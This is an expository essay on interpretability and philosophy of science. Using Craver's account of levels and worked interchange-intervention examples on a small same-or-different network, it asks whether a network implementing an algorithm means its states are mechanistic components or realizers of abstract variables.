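# Levels of Abstraction and Levels of Mechanism in Claims That a Neural Network Implements an Algorithm

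## What it means to say that a network implements an algorithm

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the outputs are right, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Researchers can read every number inside a trained network, but they can seldom tell from the numbers how it solves its task. Interpretability researchers try to explain this, often by claiming that the network implements a certain algorithm. The word "implements" is informal. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use it when the network and the algorithm behave alike under interventions, meaning that deliberate changes to the internal variables of each have matching effects.

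Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) made one such claim in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, about a small network they had trained on a same-or-different task. Each input consists of two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" when both pairs match or neither does, and "false" when only one matches. For example, the answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. The network answered every test item correctly, although the objects in the test were new to it. The researchers concluded that it first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In their words, it "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm".

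The evidence for this claim is a match between the network and a much simpler description of what it does, although the claim sounds like a description of working parts, with one piece of the network for each pair and another for the comparison. Work on levels by Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, separates two things that such a match might show. Parts of the network might be components of a mechanism, as a valve is a component of the heart. Or a state of the network might realize a variable in a more abstract description of the same network, as a target's being crimson realizes its being red. The claim could also offer either of two kinds of explanation. A mechanistic explanation identifies parts and shows how their activities together produce the behaviour. A functional analysis breaks a capacity into simpler capacities and need not specify which parts have them.

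### The task and its algorithm

Psychologists used the same-or-different task long before anyone gave it to a neural network. David Premack introduced a notable version in 1983, and it became a test of abstract thought because the answer depends on a relation between relations. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons and other primates have not been shown to. Two-year-old children can also do it, though like chimpanzees they need explicit symbolic help. Some researchers have argued that such tasks require a symbolic architecture and that neural networks could not generalize in the right way. A network that solves the task by the steps psychologists had proposed is therefore of interest.

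To compare those steps with a network, researchers write both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a function for each variable that fixes its value from the values of its parent variables. In the simplest version of the algorithm every object is either 0 or 1. The variables A1 to A4 stand for the four objects, B1 and B2 for the relations within the two pairs, and C for the answer:

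- B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise
- B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise
- C = 1 if B1 = B2, and 0 otherwise

This function is XNOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs are equal. The input variables have no parents, so the experimenter sets them. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0.

In their 2023 experiment, Geiger and colleagues considered two other algorithms that give exactly the same answers. One computes only the relation within the first pair before the final step, which computes everything else. The other carries the identity of the first object forward and does all the computation in the final step. Since all three algorithms are right on every input, the network's answers alone cannot show which one it implements. The algorithms differ in what would happen if an intermediate variable had a different value, and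 finding that out requires an intervention.

### Interventions on the algorithm and on the network

A hard intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. The variable then keeps that value whatever values its parents take, and the variables that depend on it are still computed as usual. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), setting B2 to 1 makes B2 independent of A3 and A4 and changes C from 0 to 1.

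A network is also a causal model. Its variables are activations, the numbers its units take on for a given input. The function for a unit in a hidden layer, one of the layers between input and output, multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights and adds up the results and a constant. The weights are part of the function, not variables. In the same-or-different network, the function then replaces any negative result with zero. That network takes in four strings of numbers, one for each object, and processes them in three layers of units. Researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which they cannot do with a brain or an economy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in a sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network are already plain. The open question is under what conditions a simpler causal model is a faithful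 account of them.

A common alternative to intervening on the network is probing, in which researchers train a separate classifier to recover some piece of information from the activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, object that information can be present in the activations without playing any role in producing the output. They compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it.

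The usual tool is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The experimenter runs a model on one input, the base, while setting an internal variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. The new value is therefore one that the variable takes on some input, whereas an arbitrary number might not be.

Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source input is (0, 1, 1, 1). B1 is 1 and B2 is 0 on the base, and the values are reversed on the source, so the algorithm outputs 0 for both. If the algorithm runs on the base again with B1 fixed to its source value of 0, both intermediate variables are 0 and the output is 1. To perform the matching experiment on a network, the researcher records the activations thought to correspond to B1 on the source, writes them into the run on the base, and computes the later layers from there. The algorithm predicts that the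 network will output 1. If the swapped activations simply carried the source's answer, the network would output 0, so this case can distinguish the two possibilities.

A network can give all the right answers and still fail such a test. In an example from the 2023 work of Geiger and colleagues, a tiny network computes the logical "and" of two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units with the activations (rounded)

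h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2 and h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2,

and it answers "true" when h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. That is correct for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm keeps the two inputs in separate intermediate variables and then joins them. Suppose that h1 corresponds to the first of these variables and h2 to the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm under intervention has "true" in both places and answers "true". In the network h1 takes its source value of 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the network answers "false". Each hidden unit mixes the two inputs, so neither unit can stand for one of them alone. The mismatch disappears if one first re-describes the pair of activations by rotating the axes through 20 degrees, which is a simple case of an alignment map.

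Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions on which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. When the base and source are the same input, the intervention changes nothing, and the measure is just ordinary accuracy. For a task with two equally frequent answers, guessing would score about 0.5.

In the same-or-different network, a learned alignment map scored 1.00 in the first hidden layer for the algorithm with both B1 and B2. A search over groups of neurons scored no higher than 0.60 there, and the neuron groups closest to the learned alignment scored 0.73. The algorithm that only carries the first object forward never scored far above chance. The scores for learned alignments warrant some caution because they are the best of three runs and come from the same data the researchers used to fit the alignment. But the gap between 1.00 and roughly 0.5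 is large, and it is strong evidence that these activations do more than store the first object.

The measure is now used on much larger networks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to Llama, a family of language models, to support the claim in its subtitle that the model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. But a single accuracy figure doesn't show where the algorithm fails. An accuracy of 0.8 might mean that failures are scattered across all inputs, or that the algorithm fits one kind of input perfectly and another hardly at all. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, therefore divide the inputs into a region where the proposed algorithm fits well and a region where it does not, and then ask what distinguishes the two.

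### Constructive abstraction

Interchange intervention accuracy measures, at least approximately, causal abstraction, a relation between two causal models in which matched interventions have matching effects after translation from the low level to the high level. The most concrete form of this relation is constructive abstraction.

Let L be the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level model (the algorithm). Each high-level variable X corresponds to a set of low-level variables, Π(X), and these sets do not overlap. A map π(X) takes the values of the variables in Π(X) to values of X. For B1, the set might be four units in the first hidden layer, and the map would send some patterns of activation across those units to 1 and others to 0. A map need not be defined for every pattern, but it must send at least one pattern to each value of X. Some low-level variables may have no counterpart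 in the algorithm.

Taken together, the maps yield two translations. One, τ, takes a complete state of the network to a complete state of the algorithm. The other, ω, takes an intervention that fixes whole sets of low-level variables to an intervention on the corresponding high-level variables. Write Run(L, i) for the values that all the variables of L take under the intervention i. Then H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

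τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the outcome. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. The two results must always match.

Researchers can derive the map for an intermediate variable such as B1 by assigning each activation pattern the value that B1 has on the input that produced the pattern, as Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction*. If two inputs produce the same pattern but differ in the value of B1, no map can be right for both, and the abstraction fails for that choice of units.

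The same work proves that every such alignment can be broken down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. All three discard detail, but constructive abstraction requires them to preserve the effects of interventions. Dropping B2 from the algorithm leaves a model that computes only the first pair's relation, and any network that has the full algorithm as a constructive abstraction also has this reduced model as one. The reduced model's high score, up to 0.99 in the first hidden layer, is therefore unsurprising. A high score shows that an algorithm fits the network, but other algorithms may fit it too.

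The formal condition is also stricter than the measurement. It must hold for every intervention in the range of ω and every variable of the algorithm, whereas interchange intervention accuracy averages over the interventions tried and compares only the outputs. The objects in the same-or-different experiment were random strings of numbers, so nobody could have tried every intervention. Even a score of 1.00 is therefore evidence for the relation, not proof.

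Strictly, the trained network does not meet the condition. The researchers found no groups of neurons that would serve as B1 and B2, and the algorithm appeared only after they rotated the activations in a hidden layer. In their 2025 account, Geiger and colleagues therefore define a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted re-description of the system. How informative this definition is depends on which re-descriptions one permits. Sutter and colleagues hold that matching behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network, even when only rotations or other linear maps are allowed.

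### Marr's levels, mechanisms and the word "mechanistic"

Talk of algorithms in networks borrows from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that fully understanding any information-processing device takes three levels of description (Marr, 1982). His example was a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds, and one reason addition is appropriate is that the order in which a customer presents the goods should not affect the bill. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device does this, perhaps by using Arabic numerals, working from the right and carrying a digit when a sum exceeds nine. The hardware level covers the physical device, including its wires and transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register with quite different hardware, and two programmers once built a machine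 out of wooden Tinkertoys that ran a standard algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

The claim about the same-or-different network belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, where Geiger and colleagues also place the aims of this kind of research in *Causal Abstraction*. It is more specific than a claim that the network gets the answers right, but less specific than a full list of weights. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents Marr's levels as different descriptions of the same mechanism. On that reading, going from the hardware level up to the algorithmic level changes the description of the mechanism rather than moving from a part to a whole.

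Philosophers known as the new mechanists start from parts instead. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) analysed mechanisms as entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes. Other definitions followed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal version that has since been widely accepted: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Organization distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. The parts of a clock keep time only in the right arrangement, whereas the mass of a sandpile is just the sum of the masses of its grains.

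The phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. A part of the system that does not contribute to the activity under study is not a component of the mechanism for that activity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, components do not have to be compact or sit in one place. This matters for networks, where the candidate for B1 may be a pattern spread over a whole layer.

One might expect the name "mechanistic interpretability" to settle which of these ideas the field has in mind. It does not. Chris Olah coined the term, and first used it publicly in 2020, to set the study of circuits inside image-recognition networks apart from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses since then:

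- research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms, at the level of its intermediate representations
- any research on a network's internals, causal or not
- the work of a particular community, which grew out of concern about AI safety
- interpretability research on AI in general

Even the first and strictest of these uses is weaker than what the new mechanists mean. In a causal model, a "mechanism" is the function that fixes a variable's value from the values of other variables. By that standard, the XNOR function for B1 is a mechanism whether or not anyone has found a part of the network that does the comparing. Millière and Buckner, by contrast, adopt the new mechanists' notion and describe interpretability, in a broad sense, as a search for the component parts, causal interactions and organization behind a network's behaviour. A successful set of interchange interventions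 is almost by definition mechanistic in the causal modeller's sense, but to be mechanistic in the new mechanists' sense, it would also have to pick out components.

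## How Craver separates levels of mechanisms from realization and abstraction

One might say that a valve is at a lower level than the heart and that being crimson is at a lower level than being red, but "level" means something different in each case. Craver (2015), in *Levels*, traces the word to the landings of a building and treats it as a metaphor that scientists and philosophers apply to many unrelated things. He does not want them to give up the metaphor, since many of its uses are legitimate, but he thinks much confusion comes from overlooking that what is true of one kind of level is often false of another.

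To tell the uses apart, Craver asks three questions:

- Relata: what kinds of item does the ranking cover?
- Relations: what puts two items at different levels?
- Placement: what puts two items at the same level?

Craver's questions are easy to answer for levels of size. The items are objects, larger objects are at higher levels, and two objects are at the same level if they fall in the same size range. A puffin and a porcupine are therefore at roughly the same level. The table gives the answers for the three kinds of level that matter here. Craver mentions levels of abstraction but doesn't apply his questions to them, so the answers in the first row follow from the meaning of the term.

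| Kind of level | Relata | What makes one item lower than another | What puts two items at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Descriptions of a system | It draws distinctions that the other leaves out | They draw the same distinctions |
| Realization | Properties of one and the same thing | The other property cannot change unless this one does | No general answer |
| Mechanisms | Activities or properties of a whole and of its parts | It is a relevant part of the other | Only a negative condition: neither is a component in the other |

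### Abstraction and realization

"Crimson" is a less abstract description than "red" because it separates crimson things from scarlet ones. Not every pair of descriptions can be ranked this way. For example, one model could leave out the first pair's variable from the algorithm for the same-or-different task, and another could leave out the second pair's variable. Both models are more abstract than the full algorithm, but neither is more abstract than the other, because each keeps a distinction that the other drops.

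Realization orders properties into levels. Craver says that on most accounts, the same object or event has both the realizing and the realized property, and it cannot differ in the realized property without differing in the realizing one. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. For example, a crimson target cannot stop being red without changing shade, but it can turn scarlet and stay red, because more than one property can realize redness. Some philosophers add further conditions to realization, but Craver says his argument does not depend on them.

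Ranking by realization and ranking by abstraction often give the same order. If "crimson" and "red" are both true of a target, its being crimson realizes its being red. But "crimson" is a less abstract description than "red" even when the target is blue and has neither property. Similarly, an algorithm can be a much simpler description than a list of a network's weights even if the network doesn't realize the algorithm.

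Craver reads Marr's three levels as levels of realization. The hardware realizes the algorithm, and the algorithm, in the right context, realizes the computation. The context matters because the same algorithm can serve different computations. For example, a device that subtracts one number from another also counts as dividing, with no change inside it, if its inputs and output stand for the logarithms of other numbers. To divide 8 by 2, it receives their base-2 logarithms, 3 and 1, and subtracts to get 2, which is the base-2 logarithm of 4.

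Craver also calls Marr's levels levels of abstraction. This is compatible with calling them levels of realization, because theories at the three levels differ in abstraction and the properties they attribute to the system are related by realization.

*Levels* explains in a footnote why Marr's levels are not levels of parts and wholes. The algorithm is not located within the computation, is not a stage of it, and does not work with other parts to perform it. A receptor, by contrast, occupies part of a synapse, and its opening is one stage of the process by which neurons communicate. The footnote is about the algorithm as a whole. A single step, such as carrying a digit, is a stage of the algorithm, and this reading of Marr leaves open whether a particular part of the device carries out that step.

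### Parts, relevance and mechanisms

Craver gives an exact definition of levels of mechanisms. Suppose a mechanism S as a whole does ψ, and something within it, X, does φ. X's φ-ing is at a lower level than S's ψ-ing if and only if the φ-ing is part of the ψ-ing in space and time and is relevant to it. The definition ranks activities, or things engaged in activities, because an object may be relevant to one thing the mechanism does and irrelevant to another.

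Craver's main example is spatial memory. At the top level, an animal's whole memory system is at work as the animal learns to run through a maze. One component of that system is the hippocampus, a brain region that seems to form a map of locations and orientations in the maze. The hippocampus can acquire this map partly because synapses between its pyramidal cells become stronger, a process called long-term potentiation. One level further down, molecules called NMDA receptors contribute to that strengthening. Each activity is part of the one above it, and the series could continue into the chemistry of proteins.

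The word "relevant" excludes many ordinary parts. Suppose Eric plays for a pool team. His hair is part of him and he is part of the team, but nobody would count his hair as part of the team. Craver explains why by starting from an activity, here the team's victory. Eric's shot contributes to the victory and his muscle contractions contribute to the shot, but his hair contributes to neither.

Craver borrows a working account of relevance from the philosopher Mark Couch. A relevant part cannot produce the whole's activity alone, but it is a necessary member of some set of parts that together suffice for the activity. Another set might also have sufficed, so the account allows for backups. Craver's earlier work offers an experimental test, mutual manipulability, which requires that changing the part changes the whole's activity and that changing the whole's activity changes the part.

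Mechanisms also require organization. Craver gives the example of rebuilding the cells of a hippocampus into a bust of the Dalai Lama, which would keep the same mass but lose the ability to process information. He calls properties like mass aggregative, and reserves the word "mechanism" for systems whose parts interact to do something that none of them can do alone. Parts can also count as a single component because of what they do together. A synapse, for instance, consists of a piece of one cell, a piece of another and the gap between them.

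Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, explain why we might expect nature to contain mechanisms within mechanisms, starting from a parable about two watchmakers by the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon. Tempus has to hold every part in place until the whole watch is stable, so she loses the entire watch each time she is interrupted. Hora builds stable components first and then joins them, so she loses only the component she is working on. The moral is that evolved systems probably have working parts that one can treat as nearly separate. This is a reason to look for such parts, though any given system may not have them.

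### Why mechanistic levels are local

Each series of levels of mechanisms starts from a particular activity of a particular whole, so the levels do not extend across nature. Craver therefore sees no sense in asking whether the hippocampus is at a higher or lower level than the kidney's filtering units, since neither is part of the other. By contrast, the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam in 1958 divided the whole world into six layers (elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies), with every cell in one layer and every molecule in another.

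Generalizing from particular things to types can easily bring back the mistaken picture of layers. A particular pyramidal cell may be at a lower level than the hippocampus it helps to function. But some pyramidal cells are elsewhere in the brain, so it does not follow that pyramidal cells are at a lower level than hippocampi, let alone that cells are at a lower level than organs. Even within one hippocampus, a cell may be a component of the mechanism for one activity but not of the mechanism for another. Researchers therefore have to find out case by case how many levels a mechanism has and what is at each.

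Locality also explains why Craver's answer to the placement question is so limited. He says that two activities are at the same level only if they are components in the same mechanism and neither is a component in the other. He attaches no further significance to being at the same level.

### Micro-realization and the word "constitution"

So far, realization has related two properties of one thing, and the mechanistic relation has linked a whole to one of its parts. Craver also describes micro-realization, which looks like a mixture of the two. In micro-realization, all the relevant parts, organized and interacting, together realize a property or activity of the whole. For example, the movements of the heart's chambers, in the right order, together realize the beating of the heart. The movement of a single chamber is a component in the beating but does not realize it.

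Supervenience distinguishes the two relations. In a given context, the organized activity of all the parts fixes the behaviour of the whole, but the activity of a single part does not. One chamber of the heart could contract exactly as before while the heartbeat as a whole became irregular. Craver says that the whole's behaviour does not supervene on individual parts "except in special cases", which he does not describe. Presumably one such case would be a system in which everything the system did depended on the state of one part.

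Levels of mechanisms also differ from realization in causal powers. A lawnmower can mow grass and its spark plug cannot, so a whole can do things that its parts individually cannot. But as Craver insists in a reply to a critic, the lawnmower cannot do anything that its organized and interacting parts cannot do together.

In a footnote, Craver reserves "componency" for the relation between a whole and its parts and "constitution" for micro-realization, but he admits that he has not always used the words this way. His earlier term "constitutive relevance" names the relation that makes a single part a component. Even in *Levels* he writes that the opening of a receptor partly constitutes the strengthening of a synapse. Other writers use the terms differently. In *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, realization is the relation between the properties of parts and the properties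 of the whole they compose.

Asking whether a state of a network is a component or a realizer is clearer than asking whether it "constitutes" what the network does or "only realizes" it. The second question is misleading because constitution is itself a kind of realization in Craver's 2015 vocabulary. A component is one of several contributors, whereas a realizer is enough, in its context, to fix the property it realizes. *Levels of mechanisms* (Craver, 2019) again distinguishes levels of mechanisms from levels of realization, and it distinguishes both from levels of control, in which one thing directs another as a boss directs an employee.

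### Why neither relation is causal

According to Craver, components and realizers do not cause what is above them in the way a boss causes an employee to act. He takes an example from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who found a mistaken explanation of microwave ovens in a Betty Crocker cookbook. The book correctly says that microwaves make the molecules in soup move faster, but then adds that the molecules rub together and heat the soup by friction. The temperature of the soup just is, or is realized by, the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so the higher temperature is not a further effect of their faster motion.

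Several common ideas about causation explain why the cookbook's account sounds wrong. Many philosophers hold that a cause comes before its effect, but a realizer and what it realizes are present at the same time. Others hold that a cause passes something on, such as energy, but here no second thing exists to receive it. On a third view, one can change an effect by manipulating its cause. But any change to a property of the whole is also a change in what realizes it, so no one can manipulate the property separately.

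Components differ from the whole but overlap with it, which raises the same problem. The philosopher David Lewis required that cause and effect be entirely distinct events, so saying a whole sentence does not cause one to say its first half. Craver applies this to the NMDA receptors. Their opening is part of the process of long-term potentiation, so the process does not cause them to open.

People say that spark plugs cause an engine to run. Craver attributes this to an ambiguity between a process and its product. Suppose an experimenter opens the NMDA receptors directly and the synapse becomes stronger. She has caused the product, a stronger synapse, but not the whole process, because the stages that normally begin it, a rapid burst of stimulation and the excitation of the receiving cell, never took place. Craver concedes in a footnote that causal language seems appropriate if she instead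 boosts the receptors while the process is already running and the synapse ends up stronger than it otherwise would have been, because her intervention changes how the mechanism's output depends on its input. An intervention on a part can therefore be a cause even though the part's own activity does not cause the larger activity it belongs to.

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, had already given a general account of such cases. When Hal starts to play tennis, his muscle cells use more glucose, and the whole person seems to be acting on his own cells. In their account, playing tennis consists partly of nerve signals to the muscles. Those signals cause the muscle cells to break down ATP, a molecule that supplies them with energy, and the products of that reaction let the cells break down glucose faster. Causes link one of these activities to another,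 and the activities are parts of playing tennis. Craver and Bechtel call this combination of causal and part-whole relations a mechanistically mediated effect.

The same analysis explains why experiments on mechanisms look like tests of causation. Researchers damage or stimulate a part and watch the whole, or give the whole a task and watch the parts. Influence seems to run in both directions, whereas an experimenter cannot normally change a cause by changing its effect. Craver and Bechtel regard this two-way pattern as a sign of parthood, since a change in the parts is a change in the whole. They admit that none of their arguments is decisive, because someone could adopt a looser notion of causation. They also allow causation between things of very different sizes. For example, a virus can kill a general, which is ordinary causation because the virus is not one of the general's components.

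### Objections

The most direct objection to the distinction comes from *Mechanistic Emergence* (Martin 2015), a commentary on *Levels*. Martin finds the line between mechanistic levels and realization "rather frail". He argues that if the organized parts of a mechanism realize what it does, then its lower level is simply the level of the realizers. Craver's reply does not address this argument directly, but an answer follows from his claim that a whole does more than its parts only when they are taken individually. The parts realize the behaviour together, which does not imply that each part realizes it. Martin is right that the same parts appear in both relations, but the distinction survives because levels of mechanism relate a single part to the whole, while realization involves all the parts as they are organized. The distinction would be hard to apply in Craver's "special cases".

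Martin also complains that the account neglects what things at the same level have in common. If a hedge and a fence are both a metre high, why not say they are at the same level? He proposes that properties belong to the same level if the same or a similar kind of instrument detects them. Craver agrees that instruments influence where scientists draw levels, but objects that on this proposal properties and levels would come into existence only when someone measured them.

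Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, argues that the weak answer to the placement question leads to a dilemma. His example is the retina, where two kinds of cell, rods and cones, convert light into nerve signals. Rods and cones are components in the same mechanism and neither is a component in the other, so they should be at the same level. The membrane of a rod contains sodium channels, which are tiny pores. Blocking a channel changes the retina's response, and shining light on the retina changes the channel, so by the test of mutual manipulability the channel is also a component in the mechanism as a whole. It is not part of any cone, so it is at the same level as the cones. If two things at the same level as a third are at the same level as each other, the channel is at the same level as the rod that contains it, which contradicts the definition.

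One could avoid this problem by counting only direct components, those that are not components of any other component. But then a sodium channel in a rod and an identical one in a cone can never be at the same level, and the retina has no single molecular level. Eronen concludes that we should replace talk of levels with two clearer notions, composition and scale. He adds that neuroscientists seldom use the vocabulary of levels. The phrase "cellular level" appeared in less than 3.5 per cent of the roughly 16,500 papers that *The Journal of Neuroscience* published in the ten years to January 2014. This count is weak evidence, because scientists can reason about parts within parts without using the word "level", and Eronen does not treat it as decisive.

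Craver accepts the premise of the dilemma but denies that it is a problem for his account. He told Eronen that he no longer sees a need for a criterion for being at the same level, and in *Levels* he allows that two things can each be at the same level as a third without being at the same level as each other. Eronen answers that if things can be at different levels but never at the same one, the account no longer resembles any notion of levels in science or philosophy. He may well be right that "levels" is the wrong word. But distinguishing a component from a realizer requires only composition and relevance, and Eronen's own proposal keeps mechanistic composition. His criticism does count against the claim that causes always operate within a level, because that claim requires some account of what it is to be at the same level. Craver and Bechtel could instead say that nothing causes its own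 parts or the whole it belongs to, and Eronen points out that their examples support this.

Another objection is that mechanistic levels may not exist independently of our perspective. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* starts from Craver's view that a thing's function depends on what we want to explain. Functions guide the search for components. The ancient physician Galen thought the heart separated clean blood from waste-carrying blood, so he took its central wall for a filter, while William Harvey thought the heart was a pump and looked to its muscles. Similarly, a grandfather clock has no obvious division into parts until someone decides whether to treat it as a timekeeper or a doorstop. If functions depend on our perspective and determine the levels, then the levels depend on our perspective too.

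The paper supports this with two processes in the brain. In ordinary synaptic firing, one neuron passes a signal to another, and the two seem to be at the same level. In ephaptic coupling, many neurons together generate an electromagnetic field that alters the firing of a neuron. Experimenters have observed slow activity spreading through hippocampal tissue that they had cut to rule out synaptic transmission, and a computer model with such a field could explain it. Suppose that the receiving neuron in a synapse helps generate a field that affects the sending neuron. The field is at a higher level than the receiving neuron, which helps make it up, but at the same level as the sending neuron, because the two interact. The neurons would then be at the same level in the explanation of synaptic firing and at different levels in the explanation of ephaptic coupling.

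This example assumes that things that interact causally are at the same level. That assumption is a fair reading of Craver and Bechtel, but the definition in *Levels* does not require it. By that definition, the two neurons are at different levels only if one is a component in the other's activity, and neither is. A neuron that both helps generate a field and responds to it would be a harder case, because a whole seems to act on its own part. Craver would have to separate the neuron's contribution to the field from the field's later effect on the neuron, as he and Bechtel did with the tennis player.

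The broader point stands, and Craver grants much of it. He agrees that there may be several equally correct ways to draw a mechanism's boundaries, and that the choice depends partly on techniques, background theory and the description of the phenomenon. A claim that something is a component is therefore incomplete until it specifies the activity in which the thing is a component. Once the activity is specified, there can still be a fact about whether the claim is true. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* itself allows that someone who gives up on real levels can still accept real causes and real part-whole relations. One author would accept that levels depend on perspective, and the other would look for an account of functions that does not depend on it.

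## The distinction applied to a small hand-built network

Components and realizers are easiest to tell apart in a network small enough to work through by hand. Geiger and colleagues describe one in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They chose its weights so that it would solve the same-or-different task for objects that are either 0 or 1, and so that the algorithm with the variables B1, B2 and C would be a constructive abstraction of it. One can check a claim about the network's parts by calculating from these weights.

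### The network and its weights

The network has thirteen variables: four inputs, x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, y. Call the units in the first layer H1 to H4 and those in the second layer K1 to K4. The first layer compares the objects within each pair:

- H1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- H2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- H3 = max(0, x3 − x4)
- H4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

If the first two objects match, H1 and H2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two units is 1 and the other is 0, depending on which object is larger. The sum H1 + H2 is therefore the size of the difference within the first pair. Call it D1, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair D2. The rest of the network compares these two differences:

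- K1 = max(0, D1 − D2)
- K2 = max(0, D2 − D1)
- K3 = D1
- K4 = D2
- y = max(0, K1 + K2 − 0.99 × (K3 + K4))

To relate the network to the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues assign each input variable of the algorithm to one input of the network, B1 to the pair of units H1 and H2, B2 to the pair H3 and H4, and C to the output y. B1 equals 1 when H1 and H2 are equal, B2 equals 1 when H3 and H4 are equal, and C equals 1 when y is at most 0. They assign no variable to the second layer.

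The minus sign before 0.99 is a correction. In the paper's last weight matrix, both of these weights appear as +0.99, but with that sign the network gives wrong answers:

| Pairs whose objects differ | K1 + K2 | K3 + K4 | y with −0.99 | y with +0.99 | Correct C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.98 | 1 |

With +0.99, the output is positive whenever both pairs differ, so on four of the sixteen possible inputs C is 0 when it should be 1. With −0.99, all sixteen answers are correct. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe a larger network of the same design whose output formula subtracts the two terms, which confirms that the plus signs are a slip. The weight must also stay above −1, because at −1 the output would be 0 on every input.

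### Patching the pair

The base input is again (1, 1, 0, 1). In the algorithm, setting B1 to 0 changes C from 0 to 1. In the network, D1 is 0 and D2 is 1 on this input, so y is 0.01 and C is 0. Taking the first pair's state from a source input that begins with (1, 0) sets H1 to 1 and leaves H2 at 0. D1 and D2 are then both 1, K1 and K2 are both 0, and K3 + K4 is 2. The sum inside the formula for y is −1.98, so y is 0 and C changes to 1, as it does in the algorithm.

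The prediction holds in every other case too. On ordinary inputs, the pair H1 and H2 can be in only three states: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same is true of H3 and H4, so the first layer has nine possible states. Patching one pair or both always produces one of these nine states, which some ordinary input also produces. In the example, the patched first layer is what the network would have computed from (1, 0, 0, 1). Since the network answers every ordinary input correctly, it must agree with the algorithm after every such patch, and its interchange intervention accuracy is 1.00.

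This argument relies on the wiring, in which H1 and H2 receive no input from the second pair of objects and H3 and H4 receive none from the first. Researchers who study a trained network usually can't assume this separation, so they learn something from a matching result that they didn't learn from the correct answers.

The rule for B1 also needs a restriction. As written, it assigns B1 = 1 to the state (1, 1), because the two units are equal. No input produces that state, since x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. Suppose an experimenter sets both units to 1 anyway while the second pair of objects matches. D1 is then 2 and y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so C is 0. Under the rule, both pairs match and C should be 1, but the later layers respond as if the first pair differed. Geiger and colleagues exclude such cases in a footnote that limits constructive abstraction to interventions that stay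 within what the model does on actual inputs.

Another rule, under which B1 equals 1 when H1 + H2 is 0, agrees with theirs on all three ordinary states and also gives the right prediction for (1, 1). Experiments that patch the whole pair from ordinary inputs cannot show which rule is better. The claim that a state of the pair corresponds to a value of B1 therefore covers only a limited range of states and may not hold beyond them.

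### Patching one unit

Suppose a researcher guesses that H1 alone corresponds to B1. Let the base input be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the source input (0, 1, 0, 0). The first pair differs in both inputs, so B1 is 0 for both. The second pair matches in both, so C is 0. Replacing B1 with its source value changes nothing in the algorithm, so the prediction is that C will stay at 0.

H1, however, is 1 on the base and 0 on the source. Writing the source value only into H1 sets the pair (H1, H2) to (0, 0), which normally occurs only when the first two objects match. D1 and D2 are now both 0, so y is 0 and C becomes 1. If the researcher patches H1 and H2 together, the pair becomes (0, 1), D1 stays at 1, and C stays at 0.

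This failure refutes the guess about H1 but not the original abstraction. The translation from network to algorithm covers only interventions that fix all the units assigned to a variable, so patching H1 alone corresponds to no intervention on this algorithm.

Patching H1 alone gives the answer that the algorithm predicts for B1 in 176 of the 256 combinations of a base and a source input, an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.69. Patching H2 alone gives the same accuracy, and guessing would give 0.5. The network has no noise, and H1 perfectly detects one of the two ways in which a pair can differ. A researcher who saw only the 0.69 might wrongly conclude that H1 is a noisy version of B1.

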